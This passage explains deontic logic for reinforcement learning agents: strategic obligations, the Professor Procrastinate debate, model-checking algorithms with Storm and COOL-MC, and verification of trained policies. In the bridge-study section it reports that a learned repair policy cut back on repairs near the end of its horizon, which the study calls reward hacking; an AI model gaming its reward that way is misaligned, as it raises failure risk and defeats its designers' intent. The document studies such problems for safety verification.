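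An agent in an MDP has a strategic obligation to satisfy a formula if all its optimal policies satisfy it. This is weaker than verification, which requires every policy to satisfy the formula, and stronger than synthesis, which requires only one. The two-route drone could avoid the playground with probability 0.75 even without the fine, but it is obliged to do so only with the fine. Verification fails even then, because the drone can still take the short route. A checker for strategic obligations therefore needs the rewards, which it could ignore if it were checking only ability.

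Ability is also harder to define when the agent cannot tell situations apart. In the last section's hidden coin example, each way the coin can lie has a winning bet, but no single bet wins both ways. Logicians call a strategy uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations that the agent cannot distinguish. *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies* (Broersen and Herzig, 2015) discusses how adding knowledge operators to stit logic clarifies the problem. The problem does not arise in an MDP, because the agent knows its state.

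### Professor Procrastinate

The strategic ought assumes that the agent will keep to the optimal policy. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that assumption is fair, usually over a case that Holly Smith published in 1978. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept.

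Pigozzi and van der Torre reproduce the tree that Horty drew for the case:

```
accept  --+-- write ------- value 10
          \-- not write --- value 0

decline --+-- write ------- value 4
          \-- not write --- value 5
```

If he declines, a less competent reviewer takes over. The outcome where he declines but writes a review anyway is worth 4, since it wastes his time and helps nobody else.

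Possibilists think Procrastinate ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines possibilism as the view that an agent ought to do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over the rest of its life. Here that series is "accept and write", which includes accepting. Actualists think he ought to decline, because they compare what would in fact happen if he accepted, worth 0, with what would happen if he declined, worth 5. Both sides can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do and still disagree about which of those acts count as options when he decides.

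Possibilists start from the idea that laziness is no excuse. If actualism is right, Procrastinate escapes a duty to accept simply because he would neglect the work, and a worse character would free him from more duties. Actualism also gives him obligations that he cannot jointly meet. If he accepted and wrote, the result would be worth 10, so by the actualist test he ought to accept and write, but he also ought to decline. Smith and others reformulated actualism to avoid such pairs of obligations. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, shows that an actualist who accepts the simple test has to give up deontic inheritance, the principle that if one ought to do p, and p entails q, one ought to do q.

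Actualists reply that possibilism is dangerous to follow. In Smith's original version, the professor is asked to comment on a graduate student's job talk. If she agrees and then does nothing, the student gets no job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. A professor who agrees out of duty, knowing that she will not comment, therefore ruins the student's chances. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and comment, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not comment. These obligations are consistent, but someone who knows her own habits has to use the conditional one to decide what to do today.

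If Procrastinate asks a friend for advice, the friend should presumably tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees but denies that this shows what Procrastinate ought to do. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we say, we should tell the child to turn left, even though the child ought to turn right.

Christopher Woodard's example is harder for the possibilist because it involves no wrongdoing that could make us reluctant to excuse the agent. A different Smith is afraid of flying and would not board a plane even with a ticket, so it seems foolish for Smith to buy one. Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats prudence and morality alike, since what counts in both is what the agent can control. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the possibilist still recommends buying a ticket that Smith would not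 use.

According to a third position, what an agent ought to do depends on what the agent controls now. Nair presents a simplified form of it, drawing on work by Smith, Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross. Suppose that if Procrastinate firmly intended today to accept and write the review, he would write it. Then it is up to him today whether it gets written, and he ought to accept. But if he would fail to write it whatever he intended today, the failure is outside his present control, and he ought to decline.

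### Where the quality function stands

EAU's definition of quality commits it to possibilism. Q(K) uses the maximum over the actions available later, so

Q(accept) = max(10, 0) = 10 and Q(decline) = max(4, 5) = 5.

Accepting is the only optimal action, so Procrastinate has a momentary obligation to accept. He also has a strategic obligation to accept and write. The calculation does not include the fact that he would not write. Deontic inheritance also holds, since a policy that guarantees "accept and write" also guarantees "accept".

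To get the actualist verdict, one replaces the best later action with the one the agent would actually take. If π is the policy the agent really follows, the new quality is

Qπ(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · Qπ(π(m′)), summed over the moments m′ that K can lead to next.

This gives Qπ(accept) = 0 and Qπ(decline) = 5. Reinforcement learning uses both an action's value under optimal play and its value under a given policy, Qπ. The two are equal if the given policy is optimal, so actualists and possibilists disagree only about agents that will later choose badly.

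An argument by the logician Sven Ove Hansson, which Nair quotes, might be used to defend the maximum. If I let the probability that I will choose one of two options influence my choice between them, I am not really treating both as open. This argument works well for the choice I am making now but is less convincing for one I will make next month, when I may have forgotten today's reasons.

In Horty's own theory, the answer depends on the field. If the field covers the whole tree, accepting and then writing is the only optimal strategy, so Procrastinate ought to accept, as possibilists think. Narrowing the field to the first moment removes that obligation but does not create an obligation to decline, as actualists want. Accepting can lead to 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5, so neither dominates, and Procrastinate is permitted to do either. The narrow field leaves his later choice uncertain,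 whereas actualists take the outcome as already known. According to Nair, Horty admits that the theory has no obvious way to accommodate actualism. Horty suggests that actualists may mean a conditional claim, that Procrastinate ought to decline given that he will not write. But possibilists agree with that claim, so it cannot be what the two sides dispute.

Horty does not explain how to choose the field either. Nair proposes that it contain exactly the choices now under the agent's intentional control, which would bring Horty's theory close to the third position. Even then, a Procrastinate who cannot control his future self would be permitted, but not required, to decline.

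### A policy that will err later

A learned policy can be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose that training left one fault in the network of the drone with the fine and the detour, so that at the river the drone always takes the detour over the playground. Setting out on the long route is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, compared with 7.2 for the short route. The drone still has a strategic obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75, and its optimal first action is still the long route. But if it takes the long route with its faulty network, it is certain to fly over the playground.

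A much smaller fault can reverse the actualist's verdict. If the network takes the detour with probability e whenever it reaches the river, the long route is worth 7.5 − 5.4e, which is less than the short route is worth once e exceeds 1/18. But on the long route the drone avoids the playground with probability 0.9 × (1 − e), which is at least 0.75 as long as e is at most 1/6. For error rates between 1/18 and 1/6, an obligation based on the policy's own later behaviour would therefore favour the short route, which fails the requirement, over the long route, which meets it.

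This is a good reason to assume perfect later play when checking whether the designers chose the right reward. The fine favours avoiding the playground, and the fault at the river comes from training. If the drone's obligations changed with its faults, a badly trained network would have weaker obligations than a good one with the same reward, and the designers might look for a mistake in the reward when they should retrain the network.

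An operator deciding today whether to send the faulty drone out on the long route faces a different question. The drone's weights are fixed, and a network without memory computes its action at the river from that state alone, so nothing it does at the depot will change that action. On the view that only choices under present control count as options, the detour is outside the drone's control, as Procrastinate's failure may be outside his, and the operator should include the detour in the calculation. Horty avoided expected value partly because the probabilities of a free agent's choices are often unavailable or meaningless. For a trained network, anyone can get them easily by running it on the river state and seeing which action it outputs.

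EAU can accommodate the operator if the modeller moves the fault from the policy into the environment. The drone then has a single action at the river instead of a choice, and that action leads over the playground with probability e. Q(K) now includes the error, which changes the obligations so that the drone ought to take the short route when e is above 1/18. The modeller therefore has to decide whether to treat a later mistake as the agent's choice or as something that happens to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the agent's later actions as choices, so their strategic obligations describe what an agent that makes no mistakes ought to do given the reward. Whether the trained network meets those obligations has to be checked separately.

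## The algorithm for checking a strategic obligation

An agent has a strategic obligation when every optimal policy of its MDP guarantees the formula. In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published an algorithm that checks this. Its input is an MDP with rewards and an obligation ⊗[α s-stit: φ], where φ is a PCTL formula. It has three steps:

1. Value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, finds an optimal policy.
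2. The program deletes every action that this policy does not choose. One action per state remains, so the MDP has become a Markov chain.
3. Storm checks φ on the chain. If φ is true in the initial state, the agent has the obligation.

The policy in step 1 comes from the model's rewards and transition probabilities, so the algorithm does not use the trained network. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that their program can handle MDPs with tens of thousands of states.

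### Finding an optimal policy

Take the drone with the fine of 5 points for flying over the playground and the possible detour from the river. Value iteration keeps an estimate of each state's value. All estimates start at zero. Each sweep then recomputes them from the previous ones, using the action that currently looks best:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( R(s′) + γ · V_old(s′) ).

With γ = 1, a move to the hospital earns 10 − 1 = 9, a move to the river earns −1, and a move to the playground earns −1 − 5 = −6. The estimates for each action are:

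| Sweep | Playground: on | River: on | River: detour | Depot: short | Depot: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | −6 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

After one sweep the short route looks better, because the estimates cover only one move and the long route never reaches the hospital in one move. The second sweep corrects this and the third changes nothing, so the program can stop. The optimal policy is to take the long route and fly straight on from the river.

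Because every run in this model is short, the estimates reach the true values exactly. In a model with loops, they usually only approach the true values, and the program stops once a sweep changes them by very little.

### Solving for the probability

Step 2 deletes the short route and the detour, so only the commands `long`, `on` and `stay` remain in the PRISM model. To test the requirement P≥0.75[G ¬playground], Storm needs the probability of reaching the playground. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, give one equation per state for such a probability. It is 1 in a target state and 0 in a state from which no target is reachable. In every other state of a chain, it is the average over the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. For the drone this gives:

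- x(playground) = 1
- x(hospital) = 0
- x(river) = 1 · x(hospital) = 0
- x(depot) = 0.9 · x(river) + 0.1 · x(playground) = 0.1

The drone avoids the playground with probability 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is at least 0.75, so it has the obligation. Without the fine, value iteration would have kept the short route, and the last equation would have given 0.3.

A separate rule must set the hospital's value to zero. The drone stays at the hospital forever, so averaging would give x(hospital) = x(hospital), which any number satisfies. A checker therefore first searches the graph for the states that cannot reach the target and sets their values to zero.

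Substitution was enough here because no state leads back to an earlier one. Suppose instead that on the long route the drone has a 0.2 probability of being blown back to the depot and a 0.7 probability of reaching the river. Then x(depot) = 0.2 · x(depot) + 0.7 · 0 + 0.1 · 1, so 0.8 · x(depot) = 0.1 and x(depot) = 0.125. In a large model, thousands of unknowns can depend on one another like this, and the checker has to solve for them together.

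### Earlier algorithms that fix only the first action

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 algorithm checks momentary obligations. It also starts with value iteration, but it collects all the optimal actions at the starting moment. For each action, it builds a model in which only that action is available at first and all later choices stay open. The model checker PRISM then tests the formula on each model, and if the formula fails on any of them, the algorithm returns "no obligation".

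Each of these models is still an MDP, so a bound such as P≥0.75 has to hold for every way of choosing later actions. The algorithm finds no obligation for the fined drone because the detour is still available.

The open choices also change the meaning of "not". One obligation from the 2022 pilot study, on the grid with a cliff, was ¬P≤0.6[F goal]. On a Markov chain, this means that the agent reaches the goal with probability above 0.6. On an MDP, P≤0.6[F goal] means that no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.6, so its negation means only that some policy does. An agent could have this obligation and later choose never to go near the goal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas remark that the agent meets the obligation whatever its first action. The 2024 algorithm avoids the ambiguity because it checks a Markov chain, which has only one probability for each event.

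The method that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed in 2020 models an agent, such as a self-driving car, as an automaton whose transitions have weights but no probabilities. A designer chooses how to combine the weights along a run into a value for that run. For a car, the value might be the shortest time to collision during the run. For each first action, the algorithm computes the lowest and highest values of the runs that begin with it. It discards an action if that action's highest value is below another action's lowest. It then checks whether every run that starts with a remaining action satisfies the formula, which is written in CTL*, a branching-time logic that also has no probabilities.

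An agent that returns to its starting state may choose a different action the second time, so the 2020 algorithm fixes only the first action. It does this by joining two copies of the automaton. In the first copy, the starting state offers only the chosen action, and any transition back to that state leads into the second copy, where all actions are available. The 2024 algorithm needs no copies because its policy prescribes the same action on every visit.

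The 2020 test for discarding actions also fails when one action's lowest value equals another's highest. For the two-route drone without a fine or a detour, runs on the short route are worth 8 to 9 and runs on the long route are worth exactly 8. By Horty's definition, the short route dominates. But the algorithm discards the long route only if the short route's lowest value is above 8, so it keeps both routes and misses the obligation to take the short one. Changing "above" to "at least" would fix this, with an exception for two actions whose runs all have the same value.

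### Searching for some policy

The strategic stit without the ought concerns ability, so its check is a search for any policy that guarantees the formula, whatever its reward. All actions stay in the model. The equation for each state now includes a choice among actions, and to find out how well the drone can avoid the playground, one takes the action with the lowest probability of reaching it:

- y(river) = min( y(hospital), y(playground) ) = min(0, 1) = 0
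- y(depot) = min( 0.3, 0.9 · y(river) + 0.1 ) = min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1

Some policy therefore avoids the playground with probability 0.9. In Storm, the user has to request the search for such a policy explicitly. According to Storm's *Properties*, the documentation of its query language, a formula with a lower bound on an MDP refers by default to the policy with the lowest probability. So the query `P>=0.75 [ G !"playground" ]` checks whether every policy meets the bound, while `Pmax>=0.75 [ G !"playground" ]` checks whether at least one does.

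The search takes more computation than solving a Markov chain, because the whole MDP remains and the minimum makes the equations nonlinear. For a single probability bound, the algorithm can choose the best action in each state separately, so it does not have to check the policies one at a time. Checking them all would be impractical even for a grid of 20 cells with four actions in each, which has 4²⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, more than a trillion.

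That no longer works when one policy has to satisfy several bounds at once. Suppose the drone should avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75 and reach the hospital within one move with probability at least 0.5. The long route meets only the first bound, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0, and the short route meets only the second, with 0.7 and 0.7. A drone that takes the short route with probability 0.73 meets both, with about 0.754 and 0.511. Storm's `multi` query determines whether some policy meets all the bounds. The drone has this ability only if randomised policies count, and EAU's policies only allow or forbid actions, without giving them probabilities. Checking a strategic obligation avoids this problem because one can test the two bounds separately on a chain.

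### How the cost grows

Each sweep of value iteration passes once over the transitions of the MDP and multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the number of sweeps depends mainly on γ. Reducing the error to a tenth takes up to 22 sweeps if γ is 0.9 and about 230 if γ is 0.99. Deleting the other actions takes one more pass. On the remaining chain, each "until" or "eventually" without a deadline requires solving one system of linear equations, and each operator with a deadline requires one sweep per time step. For a fixed discount factor and precision, the total time is thus polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the length of the formula.

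The 2020 method has a much worse dependence on the formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove a bound of

O( 2m · ( |T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ| ) ),

where m is the number of actions available at the start, |T| is the number of states and transitions, c is the cost of finding the lowest and highest value of a run, and |φ| is the length of the formula. Ten more symbols in the formula multiply the last term by 1,024. The exponential comes from CTL*, which lets a designer nest temporal operators freely along a run. PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each probability bound.

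If the model still contains choices, as it does when searching for a policy, the worst-case running time depends on the method. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2023), *value iteration* and policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions, generally need exponential time in the worst case. Linear programming solves the same problem in polynomial time. Even so, most tools entered in competitions use variants of value iteration.

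### When several policies are optimal

The definition of a strategic obligation covers all optimal policies, but the 2024 algorithm considers only one. For simplicity, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the optimal policy is unique, and they enforce this by using a rule to break ties. Makarova and Abbas likewise describe an obligation as what holds when the agent follows "the optimal policy".

With a fine of 3.5 points, the short route is worth 8.7 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 7.65 and the long route 8.0 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 7.65, so both are optimal. By the definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75, because the short route avoids it with probability only 0.7. If the program keeps only the optimal action that comes first in the file, it reaches this answer when the short route is first, since Storm then computes 0.7. When the long route is first, Storm computes 0.9 and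 the program wrongly concludes that the drone has the obligation.

Ties between optimal policies can make the algorithm report a false obligation, but they can't make it miss a real one, because if all optimal policies satisfy the formula, so does the one the algorithm keeps. A false obligation is the worse error for a designer who wants to confirm that a reward favours safety.

Exact ties are common in toy models. Without wind, a drone crossing a five-by-five grid of cells from corner to corner has 70 shortest routes, and if every cell has the same cost, they all have the same value. If some of these routes cross a playground, the result of the check may depend on the tie-breaking rule.

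Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that one could change the algorithm to return "true" only if all optimal policies satisfy the obligation. Testing them one by one would be slow, since 20 states with two best actions each give more than a million policies. It is better to delete only the actions that are not optimal and check the worst case over the policies that remain. With the fine of 3.5, this removes the detour and keeps both routes. The highest probability of reaching the playground is max(0.3, 0.1) = 0.3, so the drone is guaranteed only a 0.7 probability of avoiding it and has no obligation, whatever the order of the lines. Storm checks the worst case by default when the formula has a lower bound, so the formula can stay the same.

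The table gives the probability of avoiding the playground that each check compares with 0.75, for the drone with the detour:

| Check | Actions left in the model | Fine of 5 | Fine of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy | all | 0 | 0 |
| Some policy (strategic stit) | all | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Momentary obligation (2022) | one best first action at a time, then all | 0 | 0.7 after short, 0 after long |
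| Strategic obligation (2024) | one best action per state | 0.9 | 0.7 or 0.9, by tie-break |
| Strategic obligation with ties kept | every best action per state | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The repair is exact for a single bound like the drone's, but not for every formula. For example, both routes satisfy "the probability of crossing the playground is at most 0.15 or at least 0.25", since their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. But neither half of the formula holds for both routes, so a checker that evaluates the halves separately on the MDP returns "false". To check such a formula correctly, it has to search for a single optimal policy that violates both halves.

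The worst-case check can also miss an obligation when there is no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose the drone could hover at the depot without penalty. Hovering for one step and then leaving would be as good as leaving at once, so hovering would count as an optimal action. A drone that hovers forever would then take only optimal actions but never deliver anything, and the check would find no obligation to reach the hospital. EAU's own definition has the same problem, because it counts a policy as optimal if all its actions are. Any discount factor below 1 removes the problem, since waiting then makes the delivery worth less.

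### When two policies are nearly equal

Keeping ties does not help when one policy is only slightly better than another. The short route's value exceeds the long route's by 0.7 − 0.2f, where f is the fine. With a fine of 3, the short route is worth 7.8 and the long route 7.7, so the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75. With a fine of 4, the values are 7.5 and 7.6, and the drone has that obligation. The designers may have had no strong reason to choose 4 points over 3, yet the choice determines whether the drone ought to avoid the playground.

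The discount factor can have the same effect. If γ is below 1, the hospital's reward shrinks on the slower route. With the fine of 5, the long route is better only if γ is above 20/21, or about 0.952, so the drone has the obligation at γ = 0.96 but not at γ = 0.95. Storm doesn't discount its probabilities, so the discount factor affects the result only by changing which policy is chosen. Engineers often set γ to make training work well, without considering its effect on obligations.

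Rounding can also decide a close case. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two routes that are both worth exactly 7.65 may differ in the sixteenth digit, and a program that keeps only exact ties would drop one of them. Stopping value iteration early causes larger errors. If the last sweep changed no estimate by more than δ, the estimates are within δ · γ/(1 − γ) of the true values. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, they can be wrong by almost 0.1, and the program may rank two actions in the wrong order if their values differ by less than about 0.2.

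Errors in step 3 are usually less harmful than errors in step 1, where a tiny error can replace the policy and the probability then drops from 0.9 to 0.7. If Storm's probability in step 3 is off by one in a million, the verdict can change only if the true probability is within one in a million of the threshold. This happens when a designer picks the threshold 0.9 for a route that achieves exactly 0.9, and calculating with exact fractions then prevents a wrong verdict. Baier and colleagues also note that a small change to value iteration makes it stop at the right moment when it computes probabilities.

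One remedy is to keep every action whose value is within some tolerance ε of the best. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed a similar tolerance for deciding when later choices no longer affect the value. With ε = 0.1, the drone has the obligation only if the fine is above 4, and rounding no longer matters much. But the tolerance weakens the notion of obligation, since the agent now ought to ensure only what all its nearly optimal policies guarantee. Small losses also add up over a long run. If every action is within ε of the best, the whole policy can fall short by as much as ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 points, the entire reward for a delivery. To limit the total loss to 0.1, a designer would have to set ε to 0.001.

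Reporting how far the reward is from a tie is also useful. With the fine of 5, the long route leads by 0.3 points, and the obligation holds until the fine drops to 3.5. A designer can judge whether that difference of 1.5 is large compared with their uncertainty about the right fine.

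## Having an obligation and satisfying a requirement

In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that their algorithm "efficiently model-checks an RL agent's policy". The algorithm checks the policy that value iteration finds in the model, not a network that someone has trained. Two companies that train drones on the same model with the same rewards would therefore get the same result, even if one of them stopped training after an hour.

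Makarova and Abbas distinguish having an obligation from meeting it. An agent has an obligation if "following the optimal policy yields a Markov chain that satisfies" the formula, and it meets the obligation "if it is indeed acting optimally". Whether an agent has an obligation therefore depends on the model and its rewards, not on how the agent actually behaves.

Acting optimally is enough to meet an obligation, but it is a stricter test than a designer needs. With a fine of 4 points for crossing the playground, for example, the long route is optimal and the two-route drone ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. A network that takes the long route on nine flights in ten and the short route on the tenth is not optimal, but it still avoids the playground with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88, so it would be odd to say that it violates the obligation. A learned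 policy satisfies a requirement if the formula is true in the chain that the policy induces, whether or not the policy is optimal.

### Four combinations

In the version of the drone example without the detour, training might produce a network that always flies the same route. The requirement is still to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

| Reward | Network flies short (avoids with 0.7) | Network flies long (avoids with 0.9) |
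|---|---|---|
| No fine: short is optimal, 8.7 against 8.0 | no obligation, requirement fails | no obligation, requirement satisfied |
| Fine of 4: long is optimal, 7.6 against 7.5 | obligation, requirement fails | obligation, requirement satisfied |

Changing the fine moves the drone between the rows by changing whether it has the obligation. This does not affect whether a trained network satisfies the requirement, because the weights stay the same and the formula does not mention rewards. Changing the network moves the drone between the columns without changing the obligation.

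The drone that has no fine but still flies the long route meets the requirement only because its network has not learned the route with the highest reward, perhaps because training stopped early. If the engineers resume training, the network may well learn the short route and begin to fail the requirement, while their charts would show an improvement of 0.7 points per flight.

The fined drone that flies short has the right reward, and more training should help, but the engineers may not notice that it needs more. Its network earns an average of 7.5 points per flight, and the best possible average is 7.6. Totals vary so much between flights that measuring this difference with a standard error of half its size would take about 2,700 test flights on each route. If the unfined drone flies short, more training won't help, and the designers have to change the reward or constrain the policy.

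Gross's taxi experiments provide a similar case with real networks. The taxi carries two passengers, one after the other, on a grid of 25 cells, and nearly every move uses one of its 10 units of fuel. Two language models wrote six networks for this task, and all six complete both jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked a further requirement, that the taxi never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before it has finished both jobs. Four of the networks satisfied this requirement, and the other two satisfied it with probability 0. Gross used no reward, but if finishing the second job earned 1 point, without discounting, all six networks would be optimal. Since two of them violate the fuel requirement, the agent would have no obligation to meet it, even though the other four networks do.

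A well-trained network that is close to optimal may not have the optimal policy's guarantees, whether closeness is measured by actions or by reward. The network from the first section agreed with the optimal actions in 98.4% of states but failed its safety requirement completely. Two of Gross's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still finished both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. For the fined drone, a loss of 0.1 points of reward goes with a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 in the probability of avoiding the playground.

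### Building the chain from the network

To check the learned policy itself, engineers can use COOL-MC, which Gross and three co-authors presented in 2022. For a drone whose network prefers the short route, the tool builds and checks the induced chain as follows:

1. It gives the network the depot as input. The output for `short` is higher than the output for `long`, so it adds the hospital, with probability 0.7, and the playground, with probability 0.3.
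2. It gives the network the playground as input. The network chooses `on`, which leads to the hospital.
3. It gives the network the hospital as input. The network chooses `stay`, and no new states remain.
4. It passes the finished chain of three states to Storm, which computes a probability of 0.3 for reaching the playground. The requirement fails.

The river never enters the chain, so the network's behaviour there has no effect on the result.

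When a network's highest output belongs to an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The drone's software needs the same rule. Otherwise, the verdict applies to a different policy from the one the drone follows.

COOL-MC uses only the network's actions, so it works with networks of any architecture and depth. However, the policy must be memoryless, and the states and actions must be discrete. Engineers also need a PRISM model of the environment, even if they trained the network in a different simulator. COOL-MC does not check that the model matches the simulator.

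The reduction in size varies. In a taxi model with 8,576 states, one trained policy could reach only 252. In another test, where an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid, the MDP had 1,077,628 states and about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain still had a million states, but only about 29 million transitions, because it had only one action per state. COOL-MC built the chain in 52 minutes, and Storm checked it in under four minutes. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, the check failed even for the chain. The reduction hardly matters for a small model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also analyses the whole MDP of a sepsis treatment problem, which is small enough for Storm or PRISM to check directly.

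### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. The first version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action. Gross and Spieker's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extended it to follow every action with a probability above zero and to weight the transitions by those probabilities.

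The extension can change whether a policy satisfies a requirement. Suppose the drone's network takes the short route with probability 0.7 and the long route with probability 0.3. A checker that follows only the most likely action finds that the drone avoids the playground with probability 0.7, which is too low. Counting both routes, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76, which satisfies the requirement.

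Gross and Spieker found a much larger error, which understated the risk, on a model of the video game Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall. If the trained agent always took its most likely action, it would never collide with an object. When it chose actions at random using its learned probabilities, it eventually collided with probability 1. This is probably because the formula sets no deadline, so even a small chance of a bad move becomes a certainty if the agent keeps running that risk.

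The more accurate check took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the other, because random choices led to five times as many states. Checking the whole MDP took 0.4 seconds because Storm did not have to query the network, but the result did not show how the trained agent behaves. For example, in the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the trained agent reached the other side with probability 0.7. The result for the whole MDP was 1.0 because some policy always gets across.

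The right chain to build depends on how the agent will run. Engineers often train a policy that chooses actions randomly, then deploy it to take only the most likely action, and the simpler check is correct for the deployed agent.

### The bridge study in more detail

Gross's 2026 study of three road bridges, mentioned earlier for its 3.5% probability of failure, applies such a check to a realistic planning problem. Each year the policy network chose among 63 combinations of repairs. The full MDP had 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. The chains were much smaller. Their size varied with the property being checked, because COOL-MC stops exploring where the property is already decided.

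| Event within twenty years | Probability | States in the chain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 |
| The repair budget runs out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 56.6 |

The learned policy satisfies P≤0.05[F failed], which Gross gives as an example of a safety requirement. It is still unknown whether the agent has a corresponding obligation. That depends on the policy that earns the most reward, which may not be the safest. Finding out would require running value iteration with the study's reward and checking the resulting chain.

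That second check would help interpret another of Gross's findings. When Gross altered the network's input so that every year looked like one of the last four, the failure probability rose to 0.075. The network seems to have learned to cut back on repairs near the end of the planning period. Gross calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

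The reward itself encourages this behaviour. In each year before the last, the agent earns up to 1 point if no bridge fails, and less if it spends more on repairs. In the final year it earns nothing whatever it does, so an optimal policy may leave a crumbling bridge unrepaired. If the optimal policy also economises on repairs in earlier years, further training will not correct this, and the engineers will have to rewrite the reward.

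### Tools that verify one decision

Many verification tools examine the network without its environment, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. The user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and the tool checks whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading possible with limited noise, and the property fails if "forward" gets the highest score for any of them.

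Marabou, one of these tools, turns the network and the unsafe condition into a system of constraints and searches for a solution, which would be a concrete input that makes the network fail. Others, such as α,β-CROWN, compute bounds on the outputs over the whole input set. Suppose the drone's network also reads the wind speed w, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes these scores at the depot:

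long = 1 + 2w and short = 0.85 + 2w.

The long route always scores 0.15 higher than the short one. But if a tool bounds each score separately, it gets 1.8 to 2.2 for `long` and 1.65 to 2.05 for `short`, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive. The tool can then split the range of w and bound the scores on each part. The bounds still overlap when the range is split into halves, but not when it is split into quarters. On the first quarter, for instance, `long` is at least 1.8 and `short` is at most 1.75. More refined tools track how both scores depend on the same w, and would not need to split the range here.

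For networks built from the common ReLU function, max(0, z), it is NP-hard to decide whether a violating input exists. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, though NP-hardness alone does not establish how long the best algorithm takes. Splitting takes a lot of computation in the worst case. If ten inputs each need four parts, there are 4¹⁰ boxes to check, or about a million. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, tools that compute bounds performed better on reinforcement learning networks than exact solvers did.

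Some newer tools try to find the whole region of inputs on which a network fails. For a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, exact enumeration of this region took 6,352 seconds. A method based on probabilistic estimates covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use the results to decide where to collect more training data.

None of these results is the probability of crossing the playground, which also depends on the wind's effect after the decision. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that generate sequences. Tools like Marabou verify a single pass through the network, but the behaviour of interest develops over many passes and needs a probabilistic model.

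The two kinds of check can support each other. If a step-wise tool proves that the drone chooses `long` at the depot and `on` at the river for every permitted wind reading, the network's actions are fixed along the whole route. One small chain then covers all those readings, and the probability of 0.9 holds for each, provided that the transition probabilities do not vary with wind speed. COOL-MC alone would need a separate state for every reading, which is impossible if the readings are continuous.

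### A duty that the reward does not imply

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use "obligation" in a second sense when they turn from checking policies to changing them. Here, an obligation is one of the requirements that designers receive before they write a reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas concede that the optimal policy for this reward may not satisfy the obligation, but they still treat the obligation as non-negotiable.

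EAU was supposed to let a designer say that the drone ought to avoid the playground but does not. That statement is true of the fined drone when it flies short. The original drone, which motivated the logic, has no fine and therefore no obligation in EAU to avoid the playground, so it violates nothing when it flies short. If engineers make it fly long, it breaks its unwanted obligation to cross the playground with probability at least 0.3.

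A designer can avoid the contradiction by treating the formula as a plain requirement, without a deontic logic, but this doesn't explain why the drone ought to satisfy the formula.

Makarova and Abbas try to keep the explanation by using an implicit reward, R_d, which an agent maximises by satisfying the duty. Finding the best permissible policy is then a two-level problem, because one looks among the policies that maximise R_d for the one that earns the most ordinary reward, R. For the drone, R_d could be 1 point for each flight that avoids the playground. Only the long route maximises R_d, so the drone again has a duty to avoid the playground.

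The algorithm works directly with the PCTL formula and never computes R_d, so a designer can use it without believing that an implicit reward exists. But the theory still requires some such reward to exist, because EAU derives every "ought" from values.

### What rewards cannot express

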